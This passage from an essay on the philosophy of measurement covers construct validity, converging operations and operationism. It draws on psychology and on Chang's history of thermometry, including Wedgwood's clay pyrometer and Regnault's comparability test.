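| Anger questionnaire and fear questionnaire | Method | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Anger rating and fear rating | Method | 0.22 | 0.60 |
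| Anger questionnaire and fear rating | Neither | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fear questionnaire and anger rating | Neither | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In result A, the two measures of anger agree much better with each other than either does with a measure of fear. This is evidence that both respond to an attribute of the person that is distinct from fearfulness. In result B, the two questionnaires agree with each other, as do the two ratings, but the two measures of anger barely agree. The questionnaires may reflect a habit of ticking high numbers, and the ratings may reflect how much the acquaintance likes the person. If the psychologist had compared only the two questionnaires, she would have seen a correlation of 0.65 and might have concluded that angry people are also fearful.

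The second trait makes a third possible result easier to spot. If all six correlations were about 0.6, her two measures of anger would agree well with each other, but equally well with the measures of fear. All four might reflect a general tendency to get upset, so she would have no evidence that she had measured anger in particular. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for both "convergent" validation and "discriminant" validation, which requires a test to disagree with tests of other things. When they applied these standards to published data, the typical case did badly, and the method usually accounted for more of the variation in scores than the trait did.

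The matrix doesn't show whether two methods are really different. An acquaintance may rate someone as hot-tempered because that is how she describes herself, in which case the rating partly repeats her questionnaire answers. The psychologist has to use knowledge of acquaintances and questionnaires to judge whether this has happened, and a wrong judgement could make result B look like result A.

### A network of laws

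Campbell and Fiske's correlations can show that two measures share something, but saying what it is takes more evidence. Four years earlier, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) had described where such evidence could come from. The paper grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee that spent from 1950 to 1954 deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test.

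A test that is supposed to predict who will do well in flight school is fairly easy to check. The investigator gives it to the applicants, finds out later how they did, and calculates the correlation. Cronbach and Meehl called this criterion-oriented validation, because an independent measure of success serves as the criterion. Anger has no such criterion, because the acquaintance's rating is another fallible measure and nobody has a perfect one to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases like this, in which a test is supposed to measure an attribute that is not "operationally defined". If the test did define the attribute, there would be nothing to validate, an objection Gillies later raised against operationism.

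Construct validation depends on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network* that "nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful". The network consists of laws that connect a construct to observable things, and often to other constructs. A psychologist's network might include the laws that insults make people angry, that anger raises blood pressure, and that angry people punish whoever insulted them if they get the chance. It might also include fear, which raises blood pressure too but makes people withdraw. The psychologist can observe insults, blood pressure, punishment and withdrawal. She can't observe anger directly, but she can learn a good deal about it from its place among these laws.

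She can test the network's predictions that people's questionnaire scores will rise after an insult and that those with the highest scores will punish the insulter most. The network also explains how procedures as different as a blood pressure cuff and a questionnaire can measure the same thing. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, they do if the laws connect both to the same construct. A high correlation can also be a bad sign. If blood pressure followed questionnaire scores perfectly, even when participants were frightened, that would count against the questionnaire, because in the network, fear raises blood pressure without any anger.

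A failed prediction is less informative. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible reasons for it: the test does not measure the construct, the network contains a false law, or the experiment was badly designed. If high scorers don't punish the insulter, the questionnaire may not measure anger, anger may not lead to punishment, or the participants may have guessed that the insult was staged. The psychologist has to run more experiments to find out which, and she can test one part of the network only by relying on other parts.

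She can also avoid the work by keeping the network vague. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to use such a network to quantify a measure's validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. The complaint is about psychologists, not the method, which researchers have since begun to apply to language models. But a network with only two or three loosely stated laws rules out very little, and researchers may have nothing better at the start of an inquiry.

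### Did several operations rescue operationism?

The psychologist Randolph Grace argued in *On the Failure of Operationism* (2001) that these methods had repaired the doctrine. In his view, the psychologists of the 1930s wrongly thought that one operation was enough to define a new concept. Bridgman did not make this mistake, as his own examples of multiple operations show, and psychologists corrected it in the 1950s when they adopted what Grace called converging operationism. Grace even claimed that it is the only potentially valid way to draw conclusions about unobservable constructs from data.

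Green replied in *Operationism again* that the number of operations had never been the problem. He returned to Russell's objection that if each operation defines its own concept, there is "nothing for the operations to converge upon". They could still converge on each other, but that would mean no more than Russell's thermometer and ruler both reading 37. Several operations can measure one thing only if the concept is somehow "apart from" all of them, and Green admitted that philosophers still disagree about how to explain this.

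Two readings of 37 are a single coincidence, so an operationist could require the two measures to vary together across many patients. If temperature and chest width did so, a doctor could use either to predict the other without supposing that anything further explained the correlation. But the correlation wouldn't show that the thermometer and the ruler measured the same thing, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't show that bathroom scales measure height. Green's objection therefore still holds, because a researcher can't say that two correlated measures have the same target without some idea of what the target is and how it affects each measure.

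The psychologist Mark Bickhard thought Grace had confused defining a concept with measuring it and with testing a theory about it. In *The Tragedy of Operationalism*, he used an old problem about solubility to show that extra operations don't help with definition. Suppose "soluble" means "if you put it in water, it dissolves". In the standard logic the positivists used, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a stone that never touches water would be soluble. Defining solubility by a hundred tests of this kind wouldn't help, because a stone that underwent none of them would still count as soluble.

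Bickhard's other example is closer to what psychologists do. Suppose a theory of mental processing implies that one task requires an extra step that another doesn't. People should then take longer over the first task, and perhaps make more mistakes. Researchers can measure both, and results that match these predictions would support the theory. The extra step is something the theory describes, such as rearranging the words of a sentence. The delays and errors are evidence that this step happens, but the step isn't a combination of them.

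He also rejected Grace's claim that converging operations are the only way to learn about unobservable things. Physicists accepted that protons and neutrons contain quarks after high-energy scattering experiments confirmed predictions about their parts. Nobody has isolated a quark, and current theory predicts that nobody will. Grace might answer that physicists also have evidence of quarks from other kinds of experiment, which would fit his practical advice. But that wouldn't show that these experiments define a quark, singly or together, as Grace needed to show to rescue operationism.

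The disagreement has little effect on what a researcher should do. Green wrote that if Grace meant only that experimenters should take several different measures, especially of things they can't directly observe, the two of them "could not be in fuller agreement". But he objected that this good practice has nothing to do with Bridgman's original purpose, which was to give science a vocabulary that no future discovery could overturn. By contrast, one reason to add a converging measure is to find out whether the concept needs changing.

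### Bridgman's constructs

Bridgman's writings support both sides. When two ways of measuring length agreed, he took this only as a convenient reason to keep one name for both. But elsewhere in his 1927 book, he gave agreement between operations a much larger role when discussing "constructs", which physicists invent to deal with what they cannot experience directly. He divided constructs into two classes.

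One class contains constructs, such as the stress inside a solid body, that physicists can reach by operations other than those that define them. Nobody can observe the stress at a point in the interior, so physicists calculate it from the forces on the surface. But they can also measure how the body changes shape, look at optical effects in a transparent body under load, or increase the load until the body breaks. Because these operations are independent of the definition, Bridgman thought physicists were entitled to call the stress physically real.

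Bridgman put the electric field in the other class. To find the field at a point, a physicist places a small charge there and divides the force on it by the size of the charge, then repeats this with smaller and smaller charges to find the value the ratio approaches. The only evidence he could think of for a field was what happens to a charge placed in it, and that is the same operation that defines the field. He considered the field an indispensable tool for thinking, but saw no justification for calling it real.

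Chemists invented the atom to explain why substances combine in constant proportions by weight, and for a long time they had no other evidence for it. Then physicists found more and more independent evidence, until, in Bridgman's view, people were as sure of atoms as of their own hands and feet. A provisional definition is meant to start the same process. It gives a researcher one procedure to begin with while she looks for others. If she finds none, she has less reason to think that she has discovered anything beyond the procedure.

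A construct that several distinct operations can reach isn't synonymous with any one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis that a concept is synonymous with its operations. Bridgman tried to reduce the conflict by saying that, for things we don't experience directly, "physical reality" means nothing more than having these independent connections. On that reading, the operations converge on a pattern in their own results. But his verdict on the electric field suggests that counting operations is too crude a way to decide what is real. Most physicists now treat the field as real, partly because a radio signal takes time to travel from transmitter to receiver and the energy has to be somewhere in the meantime. That argument relies on conservation of energy rather than on a new way of detecting a field, so it is closer to Cronbach and Meehl's network than to Bridgman's test.

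### Short-term memory and a convergence that came apart

In the last chapter of her book on operationism in psychology, Feest asks in a section heading, "So What Do Converging Operations Converge On?" Her account of objects of research helps answer this question. Each procedure gives a researcher access to one phenomenon, which Feest describes as a fairly confined empirical pattern, and the researcher takes several such phenomena to belong to one object. The object is separate from the operations, as Green requires, but the researcher need not be able to describe it in advance.

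If a researcher can't describe the object she is studying, she may be wrong about which phenomena belong to it. In 2011 Feest used memory research to argue that scientists can give a rough empirical outline of something they hardly understand, and that this outline is tied to the standard experiments for studying it. The outline of short-term memory, for example, changed a great deal between the 1960s and the 1970s.

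By the late 1960s, psychologists had several standard experiments on short-term memory. In a digit-span test, people repeat back a string of digits, and most adults can manage about seven. In another test, people see three consonants, count backwards so that they can't rehearse them, and have usually forgotten them within 18 seconds. In free recall, people list, in any order, the words they have just seen. They do especially well on the last few, but this advantage disappears if they have to spend 30 seconds counting first. These results suggested a single store that holds a few items for a few seconds. Many psychologists also thought that people used this store for reasoning, and that information had to pass through it to reach long-term memory.

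Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood had already cast doubt on the consonant test in 1962, when they found that people forget very little on the first trial, which meant that much of the loss on later trials must come from confusion with earlier ones. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could repeat back only one or two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. If information could reach long-term memory only through the store that digit span measures, he should have had great difficulty learning anything.

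Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch tested the single store more directly in 1974. They asked people to keep six digits in mind while learning a list of words or reasoning. Six digits should nearly fill a store that holds about seven items, leaving little room for the last few words of the list. But people still remembered those words especially well. They could also still reason, though more slowly. Baddeley and Hitch proposed replacing the single store with a "working memory" with several parts, including one for speech sounds, one for visual and spatial information, and one that directs attention. Psychologists had once used digit span to measure short-term memory as a whole, but they came to regard it mainly as a measure of the part that deals with speech sounds.

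The earlier agreement between the tests was weaker evidence of a single store than it looked, because two different stores could both be small and brief. To test whether digit span and the advantage for the last few words depended on the same store, researchers had to have people hold digits in memory during free recall and see whether the advantage shrank. A strict operationist would say that digit span and free recall had defined two concepts from the start. She would have been right to separate them, but she would have had no reason to run Baddeley and Hitch's experiment, because she would not have thought that the two tests might measure one thing.

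### When agreement comes too easily

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. Two procedures with different weaknesses are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction by chance, so their agreement is good evidence that neither weakness produced the result. But it doesn't show whether a weakness they share did. For example, McGinnies's two measures agreed, but both would have given the same results if his students had simply been embarrassed.

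Researchers can also create agreement through how they choose their measures. Psychologists have often checked a new intelligence test by correlating it with an established one, and a new test that disagrees badly is unlikely to survive. After several generations, the surviving tests will agree quite well. Some of that agreement may exist because they all measure the same ability, and some because psychologists rejected very different tests as not measuring intelligence. If the first test left something out, its successors will probably leave it out too, and the correlations between them won't reveal the gap.

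When measures disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure to correct or whether they measure the same thing. A researcher could settle this by comparing them with a measure known to be accurate. A new field has no such measure, so she has to rely on some measure before anyone has shown that it can be trusted.

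## Chang: correcting and extending a measure that began without proof

Eighteenth-century thermometer makers had this problem. A thermometer shows how far a fluid has expanded, and to convert that into a temperature, you have to know how much the fluid expands as it gets hotter. To find out, an experimenter would have to record the fluid's volume at a series of known temperatures, but she can't know those temperatures without a thermometer she can already trust.

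Hasok Chang of the University of Cambridge examined how scientists dealt with this circle in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He calls it the "problem of nomic measurement" because the measurement depends on a law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general terms. A researcher wants to measure X, which she can't observe, so she infers it from Y, which she can. For this she needs a law, X = f(Y), where f converts Y into X. But to discover or test f, she would need values of both X and Y, and she has no values of X.

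### Thermometers that disagreed

Thermometer makers commonly marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. If every fluid expanded evenly, all such thermometers would agree. But when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one reads 44°C and a water one reads 26°C. At least two of these fluids must therefore expand unevenly, and we can't tell from the readings which ones.

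Most investigators thought they were measuring one thing, so they looked for the fluid that measured it correctly. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc described a test using mixtures. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must give a temperature exactly halfway between them. De Luc divided the interval into 80 degrees, so halfway was 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, while olive oil gave 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

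The mixture's temperature is halfway only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. De Luc assumed this, and he couldn't check it without a thermometer. René-Just Haüy and John Dalton had theories on which it was false. Both thought that heat was a material substance called caloric, but Haüy's theory implied that the mixture would be cooler than De Luc supposed, and Dalton's implied that it would be warmer. Because the experts disagreed, theory could not yet settle the question either.

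### Improving the measure in stages

Chang explains that scientists made progress anyway through "epistemic iteration", improving their knowledge in stages, each of which builds on the one before and can correct it. The HPS Podcast's introduction to an interview with him describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using the result of the inquiry to refine that starting point.

People first judged temperature by touch. Touch is enough to tell that a fire is hotter than snow, but it is unreliable in less obvious cases. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope, which is a thermometer without numbers, gives only one reading for the lukewarm water. People had reason to trust it because it agreed with touch in clear cases, with its liquid rising near a fire and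 falling in snow. They therefore kept the ordering that touch gave in those cases and used the instrument to correct touch in unclear ones.

A thermoscope can show that one thing is hotter than another, but not how much hotter, and its readings can't be compared with those of an instrument made elsewhere. According to NYU, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman marked thermometers by his own standards. To agree on numbers, makers needed "fixed points", events that always happen at the same temperature. An experimenter can identify one without a numerical thermometer, by putting a thermoscope in boiling water on several occasions and checking whether the liquid stops at the same mark each time. Investigators used boiling water to build better thermometers, and with these they found that its temperature was less constant than they had assumed. Water boils at a lower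 temperature when the air pressure is lower, so they began to specify the pressure at which they marked the boiling point.

Numerical thermometers left open the question of which fluid to use. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault approached it in a way that required almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Regnault called this "comparability". He tested mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and air thermometers filled with air at different densities. The table shows some of his mercury readings in degrees Celsius.

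| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The evidence against mercury is in the last column. Two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees in the same conditions, so they couldn't both be right, and Regnault could conclude this without assuming that the air thermometer was right. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. He filled one to a pressure about a quarter lower than another's, and the largest gap in the series came when the first read 339.39 and the second read 339.68. Not every gas would do as well in place of air. A thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas read 317.73 when an air thermometer read 320.68.

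Although Regnault had discredited the mercury thermometer, he used mercury thermometers in his own air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because mercury works well at moderate temperatures, and the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

The test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. The same assumption led people to distrust their hands when the lukewarm water felt both cool and warm. Chang admits that neither logic nor experience can prove it. A strict operationist couldn't use the principle against mercury thermometers, because she would say that mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass measure different quantities, each with its own value. Regnault's test therefore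 makes sense only to someone who already thinks temperature is more than a thermometer reading.

Passing the test doesn't show that a thermometer is accurate. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault showed that the air thermometer "behaved more consistently than its rivals", not that it was ultimately correct. If air expanded unevenly, all air thermometers could agree with each other and still be wrong.

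### Kelvin's scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on how any particular substance expands. He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and gives out the rest to something cold. In an ideal engine, with no friction or other losses, the proportions depend only on the two temperatures and not on what the engine is made of. Thomson eventually defined temperature so that it varies in proportion to the heat:

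T(hot) / T(cold) = heat taken in / heat given out

An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 1,366 units of heat for every 1,000 it gave out. The temperature of boiling water is therefore 1.366 times that of melting ice. If we keep the old interval of 100 degrees between them, melting ice must be 100 / 0.366, or about 273, degrees above absolute zero.

Thomson kept much from earlier stages, including the fixed points and the size of the degree, and he calculated the first version of his scale in 1848 from Regnault's observations. But he corrected the idea that zero is the freezing point of water. Something at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as something at 30, because the zero is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale these temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter is about 10 percent above the cooler.

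Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson still needed a real thermometer. The theory implied that an ideal gas's pressure at constant volume would be exactly proportional to absolute temperature. Thomson and James Joule tried to find out how far real gases depart from this by forcing them through a porous plug and measuring the small change in their temperature. They had to measure that change with ordinary thermometers, so they were using uncorrected readings to work out the corrections.

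This resembles the original circle, but here it does little harm. Suppose an air thermometer needs a correction of 0.5 degrees at some temperature, and the readings used to calculate the correction are off by 1 percent. The correction will then be wrong by roughly 0.005 degrees. The corrected thermometer is much closer to the absolute scale than the original, and an experimenter can use it to calculate the correction again. This works only if the air thermometer is nearly right at the start and the theory of heat engines is true. Regnault's work had made the air thermometer a good candidate, and by then physicists had far better evidence for their theory than Haüy or Dalton had for caloric.

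The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the questions of what temperature is and what counts as measuring it can't be answered separately. On Chang's account, scientists answer them together, a little at a time. The entry argues that this looks unjustified only if one insists on starting without presuppositions.

### Wedgwood's clay

All of this took place at temperatures where thermometers work, but the English potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of his kilns, where mercury boils away and glass melts. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), he complained that potters' terms such as "red" and "white" heat were too vague to let anyone repeat a firing. He first tried judging the heat by the colours of fired clay, then found that shrinkage was a better sign, because clay shrinks in a strong fire, shrinks further in a stronger one,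 and stays that size when it cools.

Wedgwood made clay pieces half an inch wide and a brass gauge with converging sides. After firing a piece, he slid it along the gauge until it stuck. The gauge had 240 divisions, each corresponding to a shrinkage of 1/600 of the original width. He set zero at a red heat fully visible in daylight. On this scale copper melted at 27 degrees, silver at 28 and gold at 32. His hottest furnace reached 160, at which a piece had lost more than a quarter of its width. The pieces had to come from uniform clay, so he offered the Royal Society enough space in a Cornish clay bed "to supply the world with thermometer-pieces for numerous ages".

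Bridgman later worked in similar conditions, making his own gauges for pressures that no existing gauge could measure. By operationist standards, Wedgwood had done everything required. No trusted thermometer worked at those heats, so he had made a new scale and claimed no connection with the old one. But he and his readers wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit. He supplied the conversion two years later in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), using the expansion of a heated piece of silver, which stays solid at heats low enough for mercury to measure and at some high enough for clay.

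He measured the silver in a gauge whose zero he set at 50°F. Between there and the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F, the silver moved 27.5 divisions. Each division was therefore worth 550 / 27.5, or 20°F. He then heated the silver and some clay pieces together in an oven, at two different heats:

- Clay at 2¼ degrees, silver at 66 divisions: 66 × 20 + 50 = 1,370°F
- Clay at 6¼ degrees, silver at 92 divisions: 92 × 20 + 50 = 1,890°F

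A rise of 4 clay degrees matched a rise of 520°F, so each clay degree equals 130°F. Zero on the clay scale is then 1,370 − 2.25 × 130, or 1,077.5°F, and his furnace at 160 clay degrees comes to 1,077.5 + 160 × 130, or about 21,877°F.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is far too high. Wedgwood had assumed that silver expands at the same rate above 600°F as below it, and that clay shrinks evenly across his whole scale. He had compared clay with silver over only 4 degrees of that scale, but applied the result up to 160. AI researchers run the same risk when they extend a measure to longer tasks. He was probably wrong even within the range he tested, because he put the temperature at 1,890°F while his silver was still solid, and modern measurements show that silver melts at about 1,763°F.

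Wedgwood's contemporaries did not have the modern figure, but the chemist John Frederic Daniell challenged the conversion using common experience with metals. On Wedgwood's conversion, silver melts at 4,717°F, more than four times the temperature at which things glow red in daylight. But silver melts very soon after it turns bright red, as "every practical chemist has observed it to his cost, when working with silver crucibles". Melting it took far too little extra fuel and draught to account for a rise of thousands of degrees.

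Daniell also objected to the figures for iron. Wedgwood's scale put the melting of cast iron about 5,000°F above the heat at which smiths weld iron, although welding looks like the beginning of melting. Wedgwood had noticed this gap in 1782 and reported it as a discovery that contradicted common opinion. Neither man could have shown from the clay scale alone whether the gap was a discovery or a fault in the scale. *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* describes a simpler check. Wedgwood's table has copper melting before silver, and anyone can heat both metals in one crucible and see which melts first.

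These checks showed that the scale was wrong without measuring any temperature. People only applied heat, used up fuel and watched things melt.

### What the rival methods proved

Daniell and others proposed measuring high temperatures by the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air in vessels that could survive the heat, the amount of ice a hot object melted, or the time the object took to cool. The table compares Wedgwood's figures, in degrees Fahrenheit, with the lowest and highest figures that NYU lists from rival methods.

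| Melting point | Wedgwood | Rival methods | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 1,000–2,233 | about 1,763 |
| Copper | 4,587 | 1,450–2,548 | about 1,984 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 1,301–2,590 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 1,601–3,479 | 2,100–2,190 |

Each rival depended on an assumption much like Wedgwood's. Measuring with platinum requires assuming that it keeps expanding evenly, and measuring with melting ice requires assuming that the hot object gives up the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Chang says that each method was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that their main strength was their agreement. Even this agreement was loose, since the figures for silver in the table differ by more than 1,200 degrees, but all of them are less than half of Wedgwood's. Platinum, air and melting ice involve different physical processes, so the three methods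 would be unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much.

Modern values also show where the clay scale went wrong. Each of Wedgwood's degrees was worth about 26°F between visible red heat (about 1,036°F) and the melting point of silver, but only about 4°F between the melting points of silver and cast iron. Clay shrinks much more per degree Fahrenheit at higher heats, so no single conversion factor could have worked. One recalculation in the NYU notes lowers silver's melting point to 1,893°F but still puts cast iron's at 8,696°F.

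Potters could still use the scale. To repeat a firing, Wedgwood only needed to heat the kiln enough that a clay piece stopped at the same mark as before. Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood* says that his Fahrenheit conversions were considerable overestimates, but that this didn't really matter for the instrument's use. Other people had trouble making pieces that behaved like his, which mattered much more to a potter than the temperature in Fahrenheit.

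### A rule for extending concepts

Chang thinks this kind of case shows what is worth keeping in operationism. He returned to the doctrine in *Operationalism: Old Lessons and New Challenges* (2017), and his 2019 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents operationism as a discipline for extending concepts to new circumstances. Chang takes Bridgman's useful advice to be that we should extend a concept only when we have operational grounds for doing so.

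If the meaning of "temperature" consisted only of measuring operations, Wedgwood would have had no reason to think that his kilns had a temperature in the ordinary sense. Chang asks why everyone thought they did, long before there was an agreed theory of temperature. He answers that people heat an object to kiln temperatures the same way they warm it at lower ones, by leaving it in the fire, only for longer. The object also cools in the same ways. These operations connect the two ranges even though no thermometer covers both. People can carry them out without measuring temperature, as when a foundry worker melts iron without knowing its melting point.

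Chang therefore distinguishes between extending a concept's meaning and extending its measurement. He argues that we can ask whether a measure is justified in a new range only if the concept already has some meaning there apart from that measure. The new measure should conform to that existing meaning, and it should agree with the old measure wherever both work. Wedgwood used silver to try to establish this agreement. Daniell objected that the resulting scale did not conform to what people already knew about fire and silver.

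Scientists did better at the cold end of the scale. In Siberia in the 1730s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F on a mercury thermometer. He trusted the reading because he thought instruments were not open to deception as the senses are, but his mercury had frozen. Thomas Hutchins found in the early 1780s that mercury freezes at about −40°F. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, which gauges temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He had already checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer at a still lower temperature. His result was −40.5°C, or −40.9°F, and six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree Celsius of that. Pouillet's methods overlapped over a wide range of temperatures, and none depended on mercury.

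Hempel worried that operationism would split length and temperature into endless separate concepts. Chang argues that his version instead lets scientists extend a single concept as far as nature allows, by building up specific operations in a new range and checking that they fit together. Bridgman would probably have accepted this, but it is very different from saying that a concept is synonymous with its operations, because the extension relies on parts of the meaning that no measuring procedure supplies.

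### More measures, more ways to be wrong

Chang also defends operationism as a way of making theories more testable. Karl Popper held that the more possible observations a theory rules out, the more empirical content it has. Chang points out that a theory can be tested only where it relates things scientists can measure independently, so adding an independent measure usually adds tests.

Suppose a physicist thinks that the pressure of a sealed gas rises in proportion to its temperature. If she calculates the temperature from the pressure, no experiment can prove her wrong until she also measures temperature another way, such as with a thermocouple. Each additional independent measure can make several more tests possible. If a theory relates every pair of four quantities, she can test six relations when she can measure all four independently, but only three when she can measure just three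 of them.

This explains why the diameter of the electron worried Bridgman. Physicists gave it as 10⁻¹³ centimetres, calculated from the equations of electrodynamics, but nobody knew whether those equations held at such tiny distances. Testing them would have required measuring electric and magnetic forces at known positions within that range, and physicists could determine those positions only by using the same equations. The theory still used the word "length", but physicists had no independent way to check lengths at this scale.

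The argument is a good reason to want operational definitions early in an inquiry, as Feest does. Chang remarks that psychologists took this lesson more seriously than physicists did. But the argument doesn't show whether a measure is any good. Wedgwood's scale added an independent measure and many new claims to test, such as how far apart the welding and melting temperatures are, and a number of those claims were false because the scale was bad. The argument also doesn't require anyone to treat the measure as the meaning of the concept. Chang sees some merit in the philosopher Mario Bunge's suggestion that "operational definition" is a misnomer, and that scientists should speak of "indicator hypotheses" linking what they can observe to what they can't. Such a hypothesis can be false, and Daniell showed that the one about Wedgwood's clay was.

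### Can only theory unify measures?

The physicist R. B. Lindsay in 1937 and Donald Gillies in 1972 argued that operations alone can't show that two procedures measure the same quantity. Two measures that agree where their ranges overlap may be measuring one quantity, or two quantities that happen to match in that range. On their view, we need a theory to tell which.

Chang replies that theory is not always necessary, because operations such as heating and cooling can also connect one temperature range with another. The history partly supports him. De Luc tried to choose a thermometer by theory, but the answer depended on which theory of caloric one accepted. Regnault made progress by setting those theories aside. Chemists who disagreed about what heat was could still agree that silver melts soon after it glows bright red.

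But besides seeing silver melt, Daniell had to assume that a steady fire raises the temperature of a crucible fairly steadily, and that a small amount of extra fuel can't raise it by thousands of degrees. Chang calls these basic causal assumptions, and traces one of them to a primitive idea that energy is conserved. Lindsay could fairly call that a theory, if a crude one. So part of the disagreement is about how much has to be written down before it counts as theory. Daniell's assumptions were older and safer than any theory of heat, and people on all sides accepted them.

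Rough knowledge of this kind was enough to reject 4,717°F for silver, but not to decide between 1,763 and 1,873. For that, scientists needed measures they could correct precisely, and they got them from Kelvin's theory. The kelvin is now defined by fixing the value of a physical constant, so today's unit depends completely on theory. Lindsay and Gillies are right about how measures of temperature ended up unified, but they are wrong if they mean that nobody could have had good reason to treat them as measures of one quantity before then. Without those earlier measures, Kelvin would have had no data from which to calculate his scale.

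### Settling on the wrong scheme

A process that uses each stage to improve the next could still lead to a dead end. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reads Chang's book as recommending that we try several ways of measuring the same thing and believe the methods that agree. But methods can agree and still be wrong. A test may also fail to single out one method. Regnault's test could not have chosen between air and alcohol thermometers if both had passed it and still disagreed with each other.

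Chang offers coherence as a guide to building knowledge "rather than strict justification", so he doesn't claim that agreement proves a measure correct. He borrows Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. This is a reasonable description of what scientists have to do, but it doesn't assure them that they are making progress. We know that thermometry succeeded because we can judge it by modern thermodynamics, which nobody had in the 1780s.

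Temperature may also be an unusually favourable case. Expansion, electric current, melting and cooling all depend on it in fairly regular ways, so a scientist who starts with a bad thermometer has many chances to discover the fault. Iteration can even reveal that one name covers two things. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while a thermometer in it stays at the same reading, and he distinguished the quantity of heat from temperature. A concept that covers a loose collection of things may produce no such clear result, and researchers could adjust its measures for decades without discovering that it should be split.

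Chang's later work gives a partial answer. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012) he argued that scientists should keep several systems of practice going at once, and that chemists abandoned phlogiston theory too soon. A field that has kept a rival system going can return to it when the dominant approach stalls. This takes money and effort, and nobody can keep every rival going, so it reduces the risk without removing it. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022) he tied what is real to what people can rely on in activities that fit together and achieve their aims. By that standard, a scheme that works locally captures something real. That is a fair description of Wedgwood's clay in a pottery, but its success there would not have helped a chemist who believed that the furnace had reached 21,877°F.

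## Vessonen: choosing to define a concept by its test

If Wedgwood had reported only how far each clay piece shrank, without converting his clay degrees into Fahrenheit, Daniell would have had nothing to refute. Elina Vessonen, who wrote her doctoral thesis at Cambridge under Chang and Anna Alexandrova, thinks psychologists should sometimes limit their claims in the same way.

In her thesis, *Representing and Constructing* (2018), Vessonen argued that psychological tests normally fail to represent an attribute as a quantity. A rise from 20 to 25 on a well-being questionnaire, for example, need not be the same size as a rise from 25 to 30. But she thought the tests were still good for other purposes, and that social scientists should worry more about whether a concept is useful than whether it picks out something real. In 2021 she developed this into a defence of "local operationalism", her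 term for the view that scientists can, and sometimes should, define a concept by a test, such as intelligence by an IQ test or well-being by a life-satisfaction questionnaire.

The view is local because it covers only some concepts and allows other definitions of the same word alongside the test. Where it applies, it is nearly as strict as Bridgman's thesis. For the purposes of the research, happiness is responding in a certain way to a happiness questionnaire, not the state of mind that makes people respond that way.

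### Removing the gap by definition

Vessonen finds Feest's view of tests as indicators convincing as an account of Stevens and Tolman, but she thinks it leaves researchers with a problem. If a psychologist says that an IQ test indicates intelligence, anyone can ask how they know. Defining intelligence by the test removes that question, because the concept then refers only to responses to the test.

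Vessonen thinks psychologists often can't answer the question. Test takers get tired, exaggerate, learn from earlier attempts and interpret the same item in different ways. She also cites several critics, including Andrew Maul, who argue that the usual checks on a test don't establish what it measures. Maul's questionnaires about invented attributes passed those checks.

The drawback of defining a concept by its test is that the researcher's conclusions are then about test responses. Suppose she wants to know whether outgoing people have higher well-being than people who keep to themselves, and she finds that people with high scores on an extraversion test also give higher ratings on a well-being test. If the tests define the two concepts, this result answers her question without further argument. But most readers will take "well-being" to mean how well people's lives are going, and she has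 not shown anything about that. Her definition removes the gap between the test and her concept, but leaves one between her concept and theirs.

Vessonen accepts this and asks researchers either to name the test in the claim itself, as in "well-being, as expressed in questionnaire Q, rises with income", or to argue for reading the result more broadly. This is good advice whether or not one accepts operationism. *We urgently need a culture of multi-operationalization in psychological research* (2024) reports that many findings may be artifacts of how researchers turned a concept into a procedure, and readers can't check for that without knowing the procedure.

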